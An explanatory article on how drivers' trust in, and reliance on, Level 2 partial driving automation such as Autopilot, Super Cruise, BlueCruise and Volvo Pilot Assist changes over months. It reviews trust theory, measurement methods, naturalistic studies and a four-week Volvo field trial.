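# How driver trust in partial automation changes over months of real-world use

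## Partial automation and what it means to trust it

Partial driving automation steers, accelerates and brakes a car while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. The driver remains responsible for the car at all times. Carmakers sell the technology under names such as Autopilot, Super Cruise and BlueCruise. These systems usually work well but occasionally fail, so it matters how much drivers trust them. Psychologists and road-safety researchers study how that trust changes between the first drive and months or years of ordinary use.

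Engineers place these systems on a six-level scale from SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research group, explained the scale plainly in *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019). At Level 0 the driver does everything, and at Level 1 the car helps with one part of the task. Level 2 is partial automation: the car handles several parts at once, but the driver must keep monitoring the road. At Level 3 the car does all the driving and monitoring, with a person on standby in case it signals for help. A Level 4 car needs no driver in certain places or conditions, and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere.

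The step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters most for trust, because the machine takes over the job of watching the road. In *From ‘hands-free’ to ‘eyes-off’*, St. John and Householder (2026) reported for the Associated Press in October that no carmaker had a passenger car at Level 3 or higher in production.

### How the car and the driver share the work

A Level 2 system combines two features, each of which is Level 1 on its own. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a speed that the driver sets, and slows the car to keep its distance from slower traffic ahead. Lane centring steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. When both are running, the driver has little steering, accelerating or braking to do.

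The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described Ford's version in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), its report on two crashes in 2024. A camera in the windscreen detects lane lines and objects, radar units track what is around the car, and a second camera on the steering column follows the driver's eyes and head. The system starts only if both sides of the lane have visible markings, the car is centred between them, and the driver is looking ahead with a hand on the wheel. Ford says the system may switch off during a drive in places such as merging lanes, sharp curves and construction zones, and warns that heavy rain, snow or fog can degrade performance.

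The driver is responsible for everything else: spotting hazards, judging whether the car is responding to them, and braking or steering if it is not. Some of the car's limits are easy to notice, such as trouble with faded lane lines, but others are nearly invisible. Ford designed the ACC on the 2022 Mustang Mach-E not to slow for a stationary vehicle when the car is travelling above 65 mph. A vehicle counts as stationary if the sensors have never registered it as moving. Ford told the NTSB that at long range the sensors can mistake signs and overpasses for stopped cars, and that braking when there is no hazard, known as phantom braking, puts surrounding traffic at risk. Automatic emergency braking, a separate feature, may still brake, but Ford would not expect that generation of it to recognise a stopped car reliably at highway speed in the dark. The owner's manual carries general warnings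 about ACC but does not mention the 65 mph threshold.

Level 2 systems also differ in whether the driver must keep their hands on the wheel. A hands-on system requires this and checks for torque, the slight turning force of a resting hand. A hands-free system lets the driver let go on certain roads and checks their gaze instead. BlueCruise has both modes. The hands-on mode is not limited to approved roads and works up to 113 mph. The hands-free mode works up to 80 mph and only in "Blue Zones", limited-access highways for which the car carries detailed maps. If the driver accelerates past 80, the car reverts to the hands-on mode. The car can therefore switch back and forth between modes during one trip, and an icon on the instrument panel marks the change. The driver must watch the road in both modes.

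### The main products in late 2026

- Tesla Autopilot paired ACC with a lane-centring feature, Autosteer. Edmunds reported early in 2026 that Tesla had ended it on new US cars, which now come with ACC alone; existing owners keep what they bought, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Quietly Kills Standard Autopilot*.
- Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is the company's more ambitious system, which Tesla advertises as able to drive "almost anywhere" under supervision. It costs $99 a month in the US. In Europe Tesla now sells it as "Tesla Assisted Driving", a change that Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, traced to the German transport ministry's complaint that the old name misled buyers.
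- GM Super Cruise, on sale since 2017, is hands-free on mapped roads. It began on divided highways and now covers some secondary roads as well. General Motors' *Everything you need to know about Super Cruise today* (2026) puts the number of equipped vehicles at nearly 750,000, across more than 20 models, and gives 2028 as the target for an eyes-off version.
- Ford BlueCruise is hands-free on more than 130,000 miles of North American highway. Ford has brought it from version 1.0 to 1.5, and the newest version changes lanes by itself.
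- Volvo Pilot Assist is a hands-on system. Volvo Cars tells drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and to stay as attentive as they would be without it.
- Nissan ProPILOT (ProPILOT Assist in the US) appeared in 2016 for single-lane highway driving, and a 2019 version added a hands-off function, according to Tarantas News' *Nissan to integrate Wayve AI into next-generation ProPILOT by 2027*. Nissan (2025) plans to launch the next generation in Japan in its 2027 financial year.

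### Trust, reliance and calibration

A hypothetical commuter drives a 2022 Mach-E to work. After three months in which the car has slowed smoothly behind other traffic many hundreds of times, she trusts it, meaning she believes it will slow for whatever is in front of it. Her reliance is how she uses the system: she switches it on at the same junction every morning, leaves it on until her exit, and has started to glance at her messages on the way. Her trust is well calibrated in a stream of cars moving at 50 mph, where it roughly matches what the system can do, but the same trust is too high, and so badly calibrated, at 70 mph with a broken-down car in her lane.

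Most of this vocabulary comes from Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004). They define trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal in conditions of "uncertainty and vulnerability". Vulnerability is essential because someone with nothing to lose has no need to trust. They treat reliance as a behaviour and connect it to trust through a chain from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Whether trust leads to reliance therefore also depends on other factors, including workload, a person's confidence in their own skill, and the effort of switching the automation on. The commuter might trust her car and still drive it herself because she enjoys driving, or distrust it but use the automation anyway after a bad night's sleep.

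A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of what drivers do. In *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, a paper mainly about Level 3 cars, Feng (2026) distinguishes between reported trust, the intention to delegate, actual use and the understanding of a system's limits. Feng adds that a person can willingly hand over control while being unfit to take it back.

Lee and See wanted designers to aim for appropriate reliance, which more trust does not always help to achieve. They describe the match between trust and capability in three ways. Calibration is the overall correspondence between the two. A driver who trusts the system more than its capability warrants is overtrusting it, and one who trusts it less shows distrust (or undertrust). Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. A driver who feels about equally confident in an excellent system and a mediocre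 one has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to the right part of the system at the right moment. The commuter would have high functional specificity if she trusted the lane centring more than the braking, and high temporal specificity if her trust fell as the traffic thinned and her speed rose past 65. She has neither, because she holds one general opinion of the car, formed mostly in conditions that suit it.

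They also say that trust can rest on performance (what the automation has done so far), process (how it works) or purpose (what its designers built it for). Trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile. The commuter's trust rests mostly on three months of performance, because she hasn't learned from daily driving or the manual how the ACC treats stopped cars.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) classified the ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor badly or let the machine's output bias their decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse. They found that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because designers overlook how rare the real event is. Suppose, for example, that one object in 10,000 ahead of a car truly calls for hard braking, and that the sensors misjudge one harmless object in every 1,000. Even if the system never misses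 a real hazard, the driver will experience about ten false brakings for each justified one, and may well switch the feature off. Ford's 65 mph rule prevents a good deal of this false braking, but it leaves a gap in protection that is most dangerous to drivers who have stopped watching the road.

Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the human. They thought this encourages both misuse and disuse. It is debatable whether Level 2 driving counts as abuse, but the driver's job of watching a car that mostly drives itself does seem to be what was left over after the rest was automated.

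Later driving research combined the two accounts. Kraus et al. (2019) describe calibrated trust as a state with neither misuse nor disuse. This may be too simple, since a commuter who leaves the system off because she likes driving is a case of disuse, yet her trust may be well calibrated.

Complacency, a narrower idea than misuse, means watching a system less than its failure rate warrants, usually after a long run of good performance. It is easy to confuse with a trusting nature. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people filled out a questionnaire about complacency. When the system's reliability stayed constant, high scorers caught 53.4% of automation failures and low scorers caught 18.7%, the reverse of what the questionnaire's name would suggest. This is only one experiment, but it is a reason to judge complacency by where people look and how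 they respond rather than by questionnaire scores.

Researchers use "disengagement" both when the automation stops controlling the car and when the driver stops paying attention. Both senses appear in the NTSB report, which describes work zones that do not "disengage" BlueCruise and a driver's "disengagement from the driving task". These events are nearly opposite, since the first usually puts the driver back in charge. From here on, "system disengagement" means that the automation has stopped controlling the car, either on its own or because the driver switched it off. "Driver inattention" means that the driver's eyes, hands or mind are away from the driving.

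### Why months matter

People form opinions about these systems before using them. In 2019 the IIHS told more than 2,000 drivers only the names of Level 2 systems and asked what would be safe to do while using them. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it was safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33% for any other name, and 6% thought it was safe to nap. Lee and See expect trust to depend at first on temperament, reputation and gossip, because people lack experience with the system. They expect temperament to matter less as a person gains that experience.

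A study of first drives therefore mostly measures the attitudes people already had when they got into the car. It is also too short to capture many failures. If a system mishandles something once in several weeks of commuting, an hour's test will almost certainly miss it, and only long use will show how drivers respond. Even then, drivers can go months without recognising some lapses. In a second IIHS study, 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from behind the wheel of a Mercedes with a Level 2 system. Nearly all could tell when the ACC had changed the car's speed, but most struggled to understand the display when a vehicle ahead was still beyond the system's range, and most of those without training had trouble seeing that lane centring had become inactive.

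Lee and See describe how trust developed among workers adapting to computerised plants in the 1980s, as observed by Shoshana Zuboff. It began with trial and error, moved on to an understanding of how the technology operated, and ended in something like faith. Drivers may follow the same path, or they may skip the stage of understanding. The system can also change, so a Mach-E owner who learned how one version of BlueCruise behaves may later be driving with another.

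Researchers and safety bodies interpret the long-term evidence in three ways. Some think drivers grow complacent, watching a little less with each uneventful month until they are unprepared for the failure that eventually comes. Others think drivers who have seen a system brake for shadows or lose the lane learn where they can rely on it. A third group thinks trust matters less than the others suppose, because the car's safeguards, such as gaze cameras, reminders and lockouts, largely determine how attentive drivers are.

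These interpretations predict different patterns. If familiarity is the danger, trust and inattention should keep rising after the first few months, and a failure should reduce them only briefly. If drivers learn from experience, both should level off, failures should leave lasting and specific caution, and drivers should rely on the system most where it performs best. If safeguards matter most, drivers with similar trust should behave differently in cars with different safeguards, and a software update that changes the alerts should change behaviour even where trust stays the same. Owners who stop using the features are harder to interpret, because they may be responding sensibly to a known weakness or needlessly giving up a system that works.

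## How trust is measured over weeks and months

To tell these patterns apart, researchers need to measure the same drivers repeatedly. They can ask drivers how much they trust the system, or record how they use it. Questionnaires measure trust directly, but only as well as drivers can describe it. Recordings show drivers' reliance on the system, and using that as a proxy for trust requires guessing at their reasons.

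### Asking drivers

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used questionnaire, the Trust in Automation Scale, in 2000. They grouped words that people connect with trust in machines, and drew 12 statements from the groups. Five statements, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system", express distrust. The other seven include "The system is dependable" and "I am confident in the system". People rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Researchers reverse the ratings on the distrust statements, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and then average all 12.

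McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) tested whether the scale works for modern AI in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*. In their first experiment, 270 Americans each read a short description of an AI system that had performed well or badly. Average trust in a self-driving car was 4.55 when the description said it had performed well and 2.95 when it said the car had performed badly. The scale can therefore distinguish a good system from a poor one, at least when people only read about them. The experiment did not follow anyone over time, and two features of the scale could cause problems in a study that does.

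The statement "I am familiar with the system" counts towards trust, and almost anyone who drives a car for six months will agree with it more at the end than at the start. A driver who moves from 2 to 7 on that statement and changes no other answer raises their average by about 0.4 points, a quarter of the gap between the good and bad self-driving cars. The scale also combines trust and distrust into a single average. Jian and colleagues thought of them as opposite ends of one line, but McGrath and colleagues found that the answers fell into two groups. A driver who has had many good weeks and one fright might become both more confident and more wary, and the average could hide both changes.

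Other questionnaires avoid some of this. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a 2021 review, describes a 19-item scale by Körber that scores familiarity and understanding separately from trust, and one by Schaefer in which people estimate what percentage of the time a robot will meet a given criterion.

Twelve or 19 questions are too many to ask during a drive. McGrath and colleagues cut the Jian scale to three items for this reason, and many researchers use only one. In *How Can I Trust You?*, a simulator study from December 2025, experimenters asked drivers over an intercom, "How much do you trust the system at the moment?" Drivers answered from 1 to 7, eight times per drive. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, paused their simulator at red lights and stop signs to ask for a rating from 0 to 100. Short questions can catch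 a drop in trust soon after a failure, which would be less clear in a long questionnaire at the end of the week. But a single question cannot show what kind of trust has changed, and studies are hard to compare when researchers write their own questions. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification of the "Trust in Automated Systems Scale"* (2025) warns that even small edits to an established scale can undermine it.

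Asking the same person many times also changes the answers. A driver who expects the question may start watching the system more closely to form an opinion, or may remember saying 5 last week and say 5 again to be consistent. The same rating can change in meaning over time. A 6 on the first day might mean "better than I feared", while a 6 in the fourth month might mean "I know where it fails and can live with that". Drivers who start near the top of the scale have little room to report further growth in trust. *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* (Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues, 2021), a survey of people who already drove such cars, found average trust in the car's control of speed and distance of 4.41 out of 5.

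### Watching what they do

The simplest behavioural measure is the share of miles that people drive with the system on. For the *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, had 120 people each borrow one of ten instrumented cars for four weeks. They drove 216,585 miles, including 70,384 (32%) with both the speed and steering features active. That share is hard to judge as high or low because the total includes streets where few people would use the features. It would be better to calculate the share using only the miles on which the system was available, but those take more work to establish.

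Researchers also record where drivers look, whether their hands are on the wheel, and what else they are doing, such as texting or eating. They usually track both the total share of time drivers look away from the road and the length of each glance. Length matters because a car at 70 mph travels more than 500 feet during a five-second look at a phone, while a driver who takes five one-second looks has several chances between them to notice a hazard. Researchers also count takeovers and time how long the driver needs to resume control.

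Each of these can change for reasons unrelated to trust.

| Behaviour | How growing trust might change it | What else might change it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of miles with the system on | The driver uses it on more trips | A new commute, bad weather, a lapsed subscription |
| Glances off the road | The driver sees less need to watch | Boredom, an incoming message, a check of the instrument panel |
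| Hands off the wheel | The driver expects the steering to hold | Whether the car permits it |
| Secondary tasks | The driver feels free to do something else | A busy week at work, habits from manual driving |
| Takeovers | The driver steps in less often, or later | Leaving the highway, nudging the wheel by accident |

Hand position is probably the weakest proxy for trust. A Volvo driver who trusts Pilot Assist completely may still keep a hand on the wheel just to avoid a warning. A Super Cruise driver with both hands in their lap is using the system as General Motors intended.

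The timing of a change in drivers' behaviour can help to show whether it reflects greater trust or a new opportunity. *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, a 2021 study of 16 Tesla owners, found a 32% increase in the proportion of hands-free driving immediately after drivers switched Autopilot on. Drivers also glanced down and at the centre screen more. The owners probably already trusted Autopilot to some degree and now had the chance to let go, since their trust is unlikely to have jumped in those few seconds. To measure how trust changes over months, researchers would need to check whether the increase in hands-free driving is larger in the sixth month than in the first.

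Researchers need to compare secondary tasks during automated driving with those during manual driving, since people text and eat in ordinary cars too. NHTSA found that drivers in its study did other things at the wheel whether or not they were using the features, with no relationship between the two. Researchers who filmed only automated driving might have attributed those tasks to overtrust.

### How an instrumented car works

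Since 2015, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has run one of the largest efforts to collect such data, the Advanced Vehicle Technology (AVT) study. Carmakers, suppliers and insurers belong to the consortium behind it (MIT, 2025). *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (Fridman, Brown and colleagues, 2017) described the method when the fleet had 29 cars, 23 of them Teslas. The study is naturalistic, meaning it records people's ordinary driving without set routes or tasks. Some participants drive their own cars for more than a year, while others borrow one of MIT's for about a month.

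A recording box in the boot turns on and off with the car. It records video from three to six cameras. One films the driver's face, one the driver's body and one the road ahead, and some cars have another pointed at the instrument panel. The box also records GPS location and data from the car's internal network, such as speed, steering and the state of the automation. Researchers can combine the video and vehicle data to see, for example, that a driver looked down for three seconds while Autopilot was steering.

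Staff collect the full hard drives and copy each trip to a server. They discard trips in which a camera failed, the car never moved, or someone who had not consented was driving. They also delete any trip a participant asks them to, which is ethically necessary but may remove some of the worst driving. Software then lines up the remaining recordings at 30 frames per second, so every frame of the driver's face has a matching speed, location and automation state.

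Researchers then code the video, sorting what it shows into categories such as "eyes on road" or "one hand on wheel". In earlier naturalistic studies, people mostly hand-coded the few seconds around crashes and near-crashes. Researchers can learn little from those clips about how attention drifts over months of uneventful driving, so the MIT team wanted to code all of its video. By 2017 it had recorded 122 drivers over 511,638 miles, in 7.1 billion video frames. The face camera alone produced 2.2 billion of these, or roughly 20,000 hours. That is too much to label by hand, so the team trains neural networks on frames that people have labelled and uses the networks to label the rest. This makes it practical to code long records, but any systematic error in the software will affect all of them. Studies of particular moments need far less footage. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around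 Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) used glances from 290 occasions when a driver switched Autopilot off.

The study measures stated trust much less often than behaviour. People who borrow a car for a month rate their trust in its systems after training and again when they return it, and are interviewed at the end. MIT asks them nothing while they have the car, to keep their driving natural. A borrower whose trust rose for three weeks and then fell after a bout of phantom braking could therefore give the same two ratings as one whose trust never changed.

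MIT's *Celebrating an academic-industry collaboration to advance vehicle technology* (2025) put the AVT collection at hundreds of terabytes after ten years, but little of the published work addresses how trust changes over months. Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, knew of no published study of the AVT data that focused mainly on how drivers adapt to repeated use of partial automation. Perhaps the closest work is a four-week field trial that researchers from IIHS and MIT reported together in *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024). Full members of the consortium can use the raw data internally, so carmakers may know more than they have published.

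### How well stated trust and behaviour agree

The broadest evidence suggests that self-reported trust and reliance agree poorly. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed research that measured both trust in automation and dependence on it, which is close to what "reliance" means here. The average correlation across people was "quite low", so those who said they trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. In experiments that varied how reliable the automation was, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. A questionnaire alone might therefore exaggerate how much improving a system changes what drivers do.

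Gaze data can suggest the opposite of what drivers say about their trust. In *Vehicle Automation Field Test* (2020), Morales-Alvarez, Smirnov and colleagues had 13 drivers let a research car steer itself on a test track while doing nothing else, reading tongue twisters from a phone, or typing them. Eleven said they trusted the system when they had no task, six when reading and three when typing. But they looked up at the road least often while typing, about 1.5 times on average, compared with 2.2 while reading. Someone who saw only the gaze data would conclude that they trusted the car most while typing, when the fewest said they trusted it. The drivers probably looked up less because the experimenters had told them to type, and typing takes more attention than reading.

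Other work has found a connection between trust and gaze. Cai, Demir and colleagues, in *Investigating Shifts in Driver Attention and Trust Across Manual and Autonomous Driving*, put 34 people in a simulated Level 3 car and found that trust was related to their eye movements. This may be because a Level 3 driver is free to look away, so their gaze can follow their trust more closely than that of a driver who must watch the road. Nkusi and colleagues had 45 people each make five drives in a Level 2 simulator. Both stated trust and long single glances away from the road differed depending on whether drivers had encountered the system's limits. The two measures therefore agree to some extent at the group level, but this does not show that the individuals who trusted the system most looked away longest. The experiment also cannot show whether trust affects use, because drivers were told to keep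 the system on as much as possible.

The distinction between groups and individuals matters in long-term studies because they need to measure how each driver's reliance changes with their trust. Suppose the commuter with the Mach-E rates her trust at 6 and her neighbour rates his at 4, but he uses the system for more of his miles because he drives mostly on highways. Comparing the two would suggest that trust reduces reliance, even though each of them might use the system more in the weeks when they trust it more.

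Jeevanandam and Jain examined whether drivers' use of automation reflects their trust in it. They fitted a separate model to each of 16 people in a simulated Level 3 car, who could switch the automation on and off as they liked. For most participants, these choices followed trust, perceived risk or both, and the mix varied from person to person. The evidence is encouraging but weak, because the models fitted only some participants well, each model was tested only on the drive used to fit it, and the data cover minutes rather than months.

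Stated trust predicts stated intentions. In the experiment by McGrath and colleagues, trust scores and a few other variables together explained more than 70% of the variation in people's intention to use each system. But people answered both sets of questions in one sitting, about a system they had only read about. For now, trust scores seem to be poor predictors of which drivers rely on a system most. They may better predict whether a given driver will rely on it more next month, but hardly anyone has tested that on real roads.

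### What the study designs miss

Long records usually come from few drivers. *Modeling Driver-Automation Interaction using A Naturalistic Multimodal Driving Dataset* (2022) used three years of AVT data, but the data covered only 98 trips by two Tesla drivers. It found that small movements of the steering wheel could cause Autopilot to disengage, so some disengagements counted as takeovers may be unintentional. Two drivers are too few to show what is typical, since one unusual driver could account for half the result.

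Larger studies tend to lend people cars for four to eight weeks. Borrowers have to get used to an unfamiliar car as well as its automation, so some of the change in the first two weeks may have little to do with trust. They may also drive more carefully because the car belongs to someone else and has cameras in it. MIT screens its borrowers' driving records, gives them about an hour and a half of training, and takes them for a practice drive of at least 30 minutes on a highway. Few buyers get similar training from a dealer. Trained drivers may start with better-calibrated trust and have less left to learn.

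Even four weeks can be too short for most drivers to experience a rare failure. The average driver in the NHTSA study covered about 590 miles with both features active. If a system made a frightening mistake once every 2,000 miles on average, only about a quarter of drivers would experience one within 590 miles. After a year at the same rate of use, 98% would have. A four-week trial would therefore mostly record how trust develops in drivers who have never experienced such a mistake.

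Simulators can produce failures on demand, so Nkusi and colleagues could decide exactly what each driver encountered and when. But their participants finished within two weeks, and nobody can be hurt in a simulator. If trust requires vulnerability, as Lee and See argue, simulator studies may measure only part of it.

Following owners in their own cars lets researchers study trust under real risk and over a longer period, but these owners chose the system, often paid extra for it, and may have trusted it before first using it. Surveys can narrow the sample further. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* reports on a survey of about 600 owners who routinely used their car's partial automation. That sample was right for studying how frequent users see the technology, but it leaves out people who tried the system and stopped using it.

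Dropouts can even make trust appear to rise. For example, 70 of 100 new owners might rate their trust at 5 out of 7 and the other 30 at 2, for an average of 4.1. If the 30 sceptics stop using the system and answering the questionnaire over the next year, the average rises to 5.0, although nobody has changed their mind. Comparing each person only with their own earlier answers avoids this false rise, but it doesn't explain why the 30 left.

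The same problem affects surveys that question everyone once and compare new owners with experienced ones. If people with three years of use report more trust than people with three months, experience may have raised their trust. But the three-year group may also include more enthusiasts, who bought early, and fewer disappointed owners, who have since sold the car. The two groups may also have learned on different software. Only repeated measurements of the same people can separate these explanations, and researchers still need to record which software each car was running at the time.

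## The view that familiarity makes drivers complacent

Many safety researchers believe that a partial automation system's good record makes drivers less watchful. Ian Reagan, who led IIHS's main study of the question, worried in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) that some drivers "may be getting lulled into a false sense of security over time". David Yang, who directs the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, warned in AAA's *Don't Let Your Car Do the Driving (Yet)* that drivers who gain experience with these systems "can develop complacency behind the wheel".

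### Krikorian's crash and his argument

Raffi Krikorian once ran Uber's self-driving division, where his team trained people to step in when a test car made a mistake. In *My Self-Driving Car Crash*, an essay for The Atlantic, Krikorian (2026) described how he came to rely on Tesla's Full Self-Driving. He used it only on highways at first, then tried it on a local road, where it "worked well enough to become a habit". It drove flawlessly for three years. Then, one Sunday in autumn 2025, he was taking his children through Bay Area streets he had driven hundreds of times. During a turn, the steering wheel jerked one way, then the other, and the car slowed unexpectedly. He turned the wheel to take over, and the car hit a concrete wall. He had a concussion, and the children were unhurt.

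Krikorian argues from this that machines are dangerous when they work almost perfectly, because their supervisors must keep watching for something that hardly ever happens. He describes such systems as "designed to make supervision feel pointless". In his view, constant failures would keep a supervisor alert, and a perfect machine would not need one.

He treats two separate processes as one. The first is what psychologists call the vigilance decrement, in which people get worse at spotting rare events during a long spell of watching. The second is an expectation that builds up over months, as a driver learns that the car rarely fails. A rest might reverse the vigilance decrement but would do little to change the expectation. Only the expectation predicts that a driver will be less watchful in the sixth month than in the first.

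His own crash is weak evidence for either. He had his hands on the wheel and tried to take over, he remembers the moment only vaguely, and he does not know whether the software caused the crash. A driver in their first week with the car might have crashed into the same wall.

*The Handoff Problem (Updated)* (2026), a blog post about Krikorian's essay, adds a reason for concern that does not depend on attention. It describes a hypothetical car that needs human help once in 15,000 miles, which for most people is less than once a year. Its owner would have little recent driving practice when the car needed help, and the better the car, the less practice they would have. The post also quotes an account of Google lending early self-driving cars to employees for their commutes. Cameras filmed some of them climbing into the back seat, and Google switched to designing a car with no steering wheel.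 Google employees presumably knew more about the technology than most buyers do, so knowledge alone may not be much protection.

Krikorian's argument also needs the premise that drivers' attention deteriorates faster than the machine improves. Otherwise, complacency isn't enough to make an almost-perfect system worse than a poor one. Suppose a hypothetical system makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles, and an alert driver misses one mistake in 1,000. Uncaught mistakes then happen once every 100,000 miles. Engineers make the system 100 times more reliable, so that it makes a mistake every 10,000 miles, and the driver relaxes. If the driver now misses one mistake in 20, uncaught mistakes happen every 200,000 miles, and the improved system is safer. If the driver misses one in five, they happen every 50,000 miles, twice as often as before the improvement.

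### The Volvo trial

To measure how drivers' attention changes, IIHS and MIT lent 29 Boston-area commuters a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks each and filmed them driving manually, with ACC, or with Pilot Assist. Twenty-two of them had never driven a car with ACC. The researchers compared weeks 1–2 with weeks 3–4 in each mode, using only footage from limited-access highways at more than 25 mph. In the figures below, "distracted" means engaged in "visual-manual" activity, which is anything that occupied the driver's eyes and hands, such as holding a phone, pressing buttons on the car's screen, eating, or grooming. The researchers separately coded driving with both hands off the wheel.

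*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) reported on the first ten drivers. In their 2024 preprint, Reagan and colleagues reanalysed those ten as group A and added ten drivers in group B and nine in group C.

| Group and mode | Hours, weeks 1–2 | Time distracted | Hours, weeks 3–4 | Time distracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, manual | 15.9 | 12.1% | 13.6 | 16.8% |
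| A, ACC | 2.4 | 7.6% | 0.9 | 9.8% |
| A, Pilot Assist | 1.6 | 5.7% | 1.0 | 18.8% |
| B, manual | 14.6 | 12.8% | 9.2 | 9.6% |
| B, ACC | 1.3 | 14.7% | 0.8 | 16.3% |
| B, Pilot Assist | 2.4 | 7.4% | 0.6 | 24.7% |
| C, manual | 15.6 | 15.2% | 17.1 | 18.7% |
| C, ACC | 7.6 | 18.7% | 8.2 | 17.9% |
| C, Pilot Assist | 18.0 | 31.8% | 7.9 | 33.7% |

Groups A and B behaved much as the complacency view predicts. In the first two weeks, they were distracted less often with Pilot Assist than when driving manually. By the last two weeks, they were distracted more often with it than when driving manually, and the share of time they spent distracted while using it had more than tripled. The changes were smaller with ACC, which suggests that automating steering as well as speed makes a difference.

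Group C was distracted for about a third of its Pilot Assist time from the start, roughly twice its rate in manual driving, and this hardly changed. Most of the excess came from phones and the car's controls, which took up 24% of Pilot Assist time in the first half and 28% in the second. But the group spent less than 1% of that time manipulating a phone, the category that covers texting. Holding a phone seems to account for much of the rest, since these drivers did that for 9% of all their recorded driving. That is probably less dangerous than typing on a phone, though not harmless.

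The researchers compared behaviour using odds ratios. The odds of a behaviour are the time spent doing it divided by the time spent not doing it, and an odds ratio divides one set of odds by another, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. With Pilot Assist, group B's odds of distraction in the second half were 4.37 times those in the first, with a 95% interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 1.20 to 15.8. Group A's ratio was 3.28, but its interval of 0.96 to 11.2 just includes 1.

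Some of group A's change had nothing to do with automation. When driving manually, the group's odds of distraction rose by 39%, and its odds of manipulating a phone nearly quadrupled. The odds ratio for manipulating a phone with Pilot Assist was higher, at 6.57, but its interval of 0.04 to 1,065 is too wide to be useful. These drivers may have been getting used to a borrowed car with cameras in it.

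### Four minutes of hands-free driving

In the trial's most striking result, Group A had both hands off the steering wheel for 0.5% of Pilot Assist time in the first two weeks and 6.2% in the last two. These percentages give odds of about 0.005 and 0.066, a ratio of roughly 13. The researchers' model, which accounts for repeated observations of the same people, gave an odds ratio of 9.55, with an interval of 2.73 to 33.4. The increase therefore seems too large to be due to chance, though its size is very uncertain.

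The increase amounts to about three minutes of hands-free driving. Group A's ten drivers recorded 1.6 hours with Pilot Assist in the first half and had their hands off the wheel for 0.5% of that time, or about half a minute. In the second half, they recorded 1.0 hour and had their hands off for 6.2% of it, or under four minutes. The average hands-free stretch lasted 5.4 seconds in the first half and 11.1 seconds in the second, which implies about five stretches in the first half and 20 in the second across all ten drivers. One driver resting their arms could have produced most of the change.

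Group B did not show the same pattern. Its drivers had at least one hand on the wheel for 99.9% of Pilot Assist time in the first half and all of it in the second. The share of Pilot Assist time they spent on tasks such as eating and grooming rose from 1.1% to 24.0%, while the share spent using phones and the car's controls fell from 6.7% to 1.3%. These amounts are also small, since 24% of 0.6 hours is less than nine minutes. Drivers in both groups found something else to do, but what they did varied so much that no single behaviour, and certainly not hands-free driving, can represent complacency in general.

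### Why group C was different

During the trial, a Volvo dealer updated the cars' software at a routine service in June 2017, between groups A and B. The researchers had not requested this, and the dealer's paperwork explained little, so a researcher who knew the cars took one for a test drive. Lane centring now stayed on through tunnels, curves and unmarked stretches beside exits, where it had previously dropped out.

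In July 2018, before group C began, a second update strengthened the warnings to hold the wheel. Previously, an orange steering-wheel icon appeared with a text message, followed by a warning sound. If the driver still did nothing, a sustained sound played and Pilot Assist switched off. After the update, the icon showed two hands on a wheel and turned from orange to red, while the tones repeated and then quickened into pulses before the system switched off. Volvo representatives told the researchers that the updates also let drivers steer more themselves without cancelling lane centring.

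The researchers changed two other things for group C. Groups A and B heard training scripts drawn largely from Volvo's material. The scripts focused on where the system works and what it cannot do, and the drivers then tried it themselves. Group C heard more about the benefits and watched a researcher use the system before trying it.

The recruitment rule also changed. The first 20 drivers said they commuted five days a week, with at least 30 minutes of highway driving each way. Group C's drivers said they commuted three or four times a week and covered at least 100 highway miles. IIHS described the new rule as a way to enrol people who drove a lot on highways, although the old rule, as written, required more driving. Even so, group C recorded more than twice as many highway hours as either of the other groups. Drivers' descriptions of their commutes were evidently a poor guide to how much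 highway driving the cameras recorded, though the researchers also discarded video shot in bad light, which may explain part of the difference.

Group C therefore differed from group B in its warnings, training and recruitment. With two versions of each, the trial covered only two of eight possible combinations, and no statistical adjustment can recover results for the other six from 19 people. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), Reagan said the team could not be sure the differences between groups had anything to do with the software.

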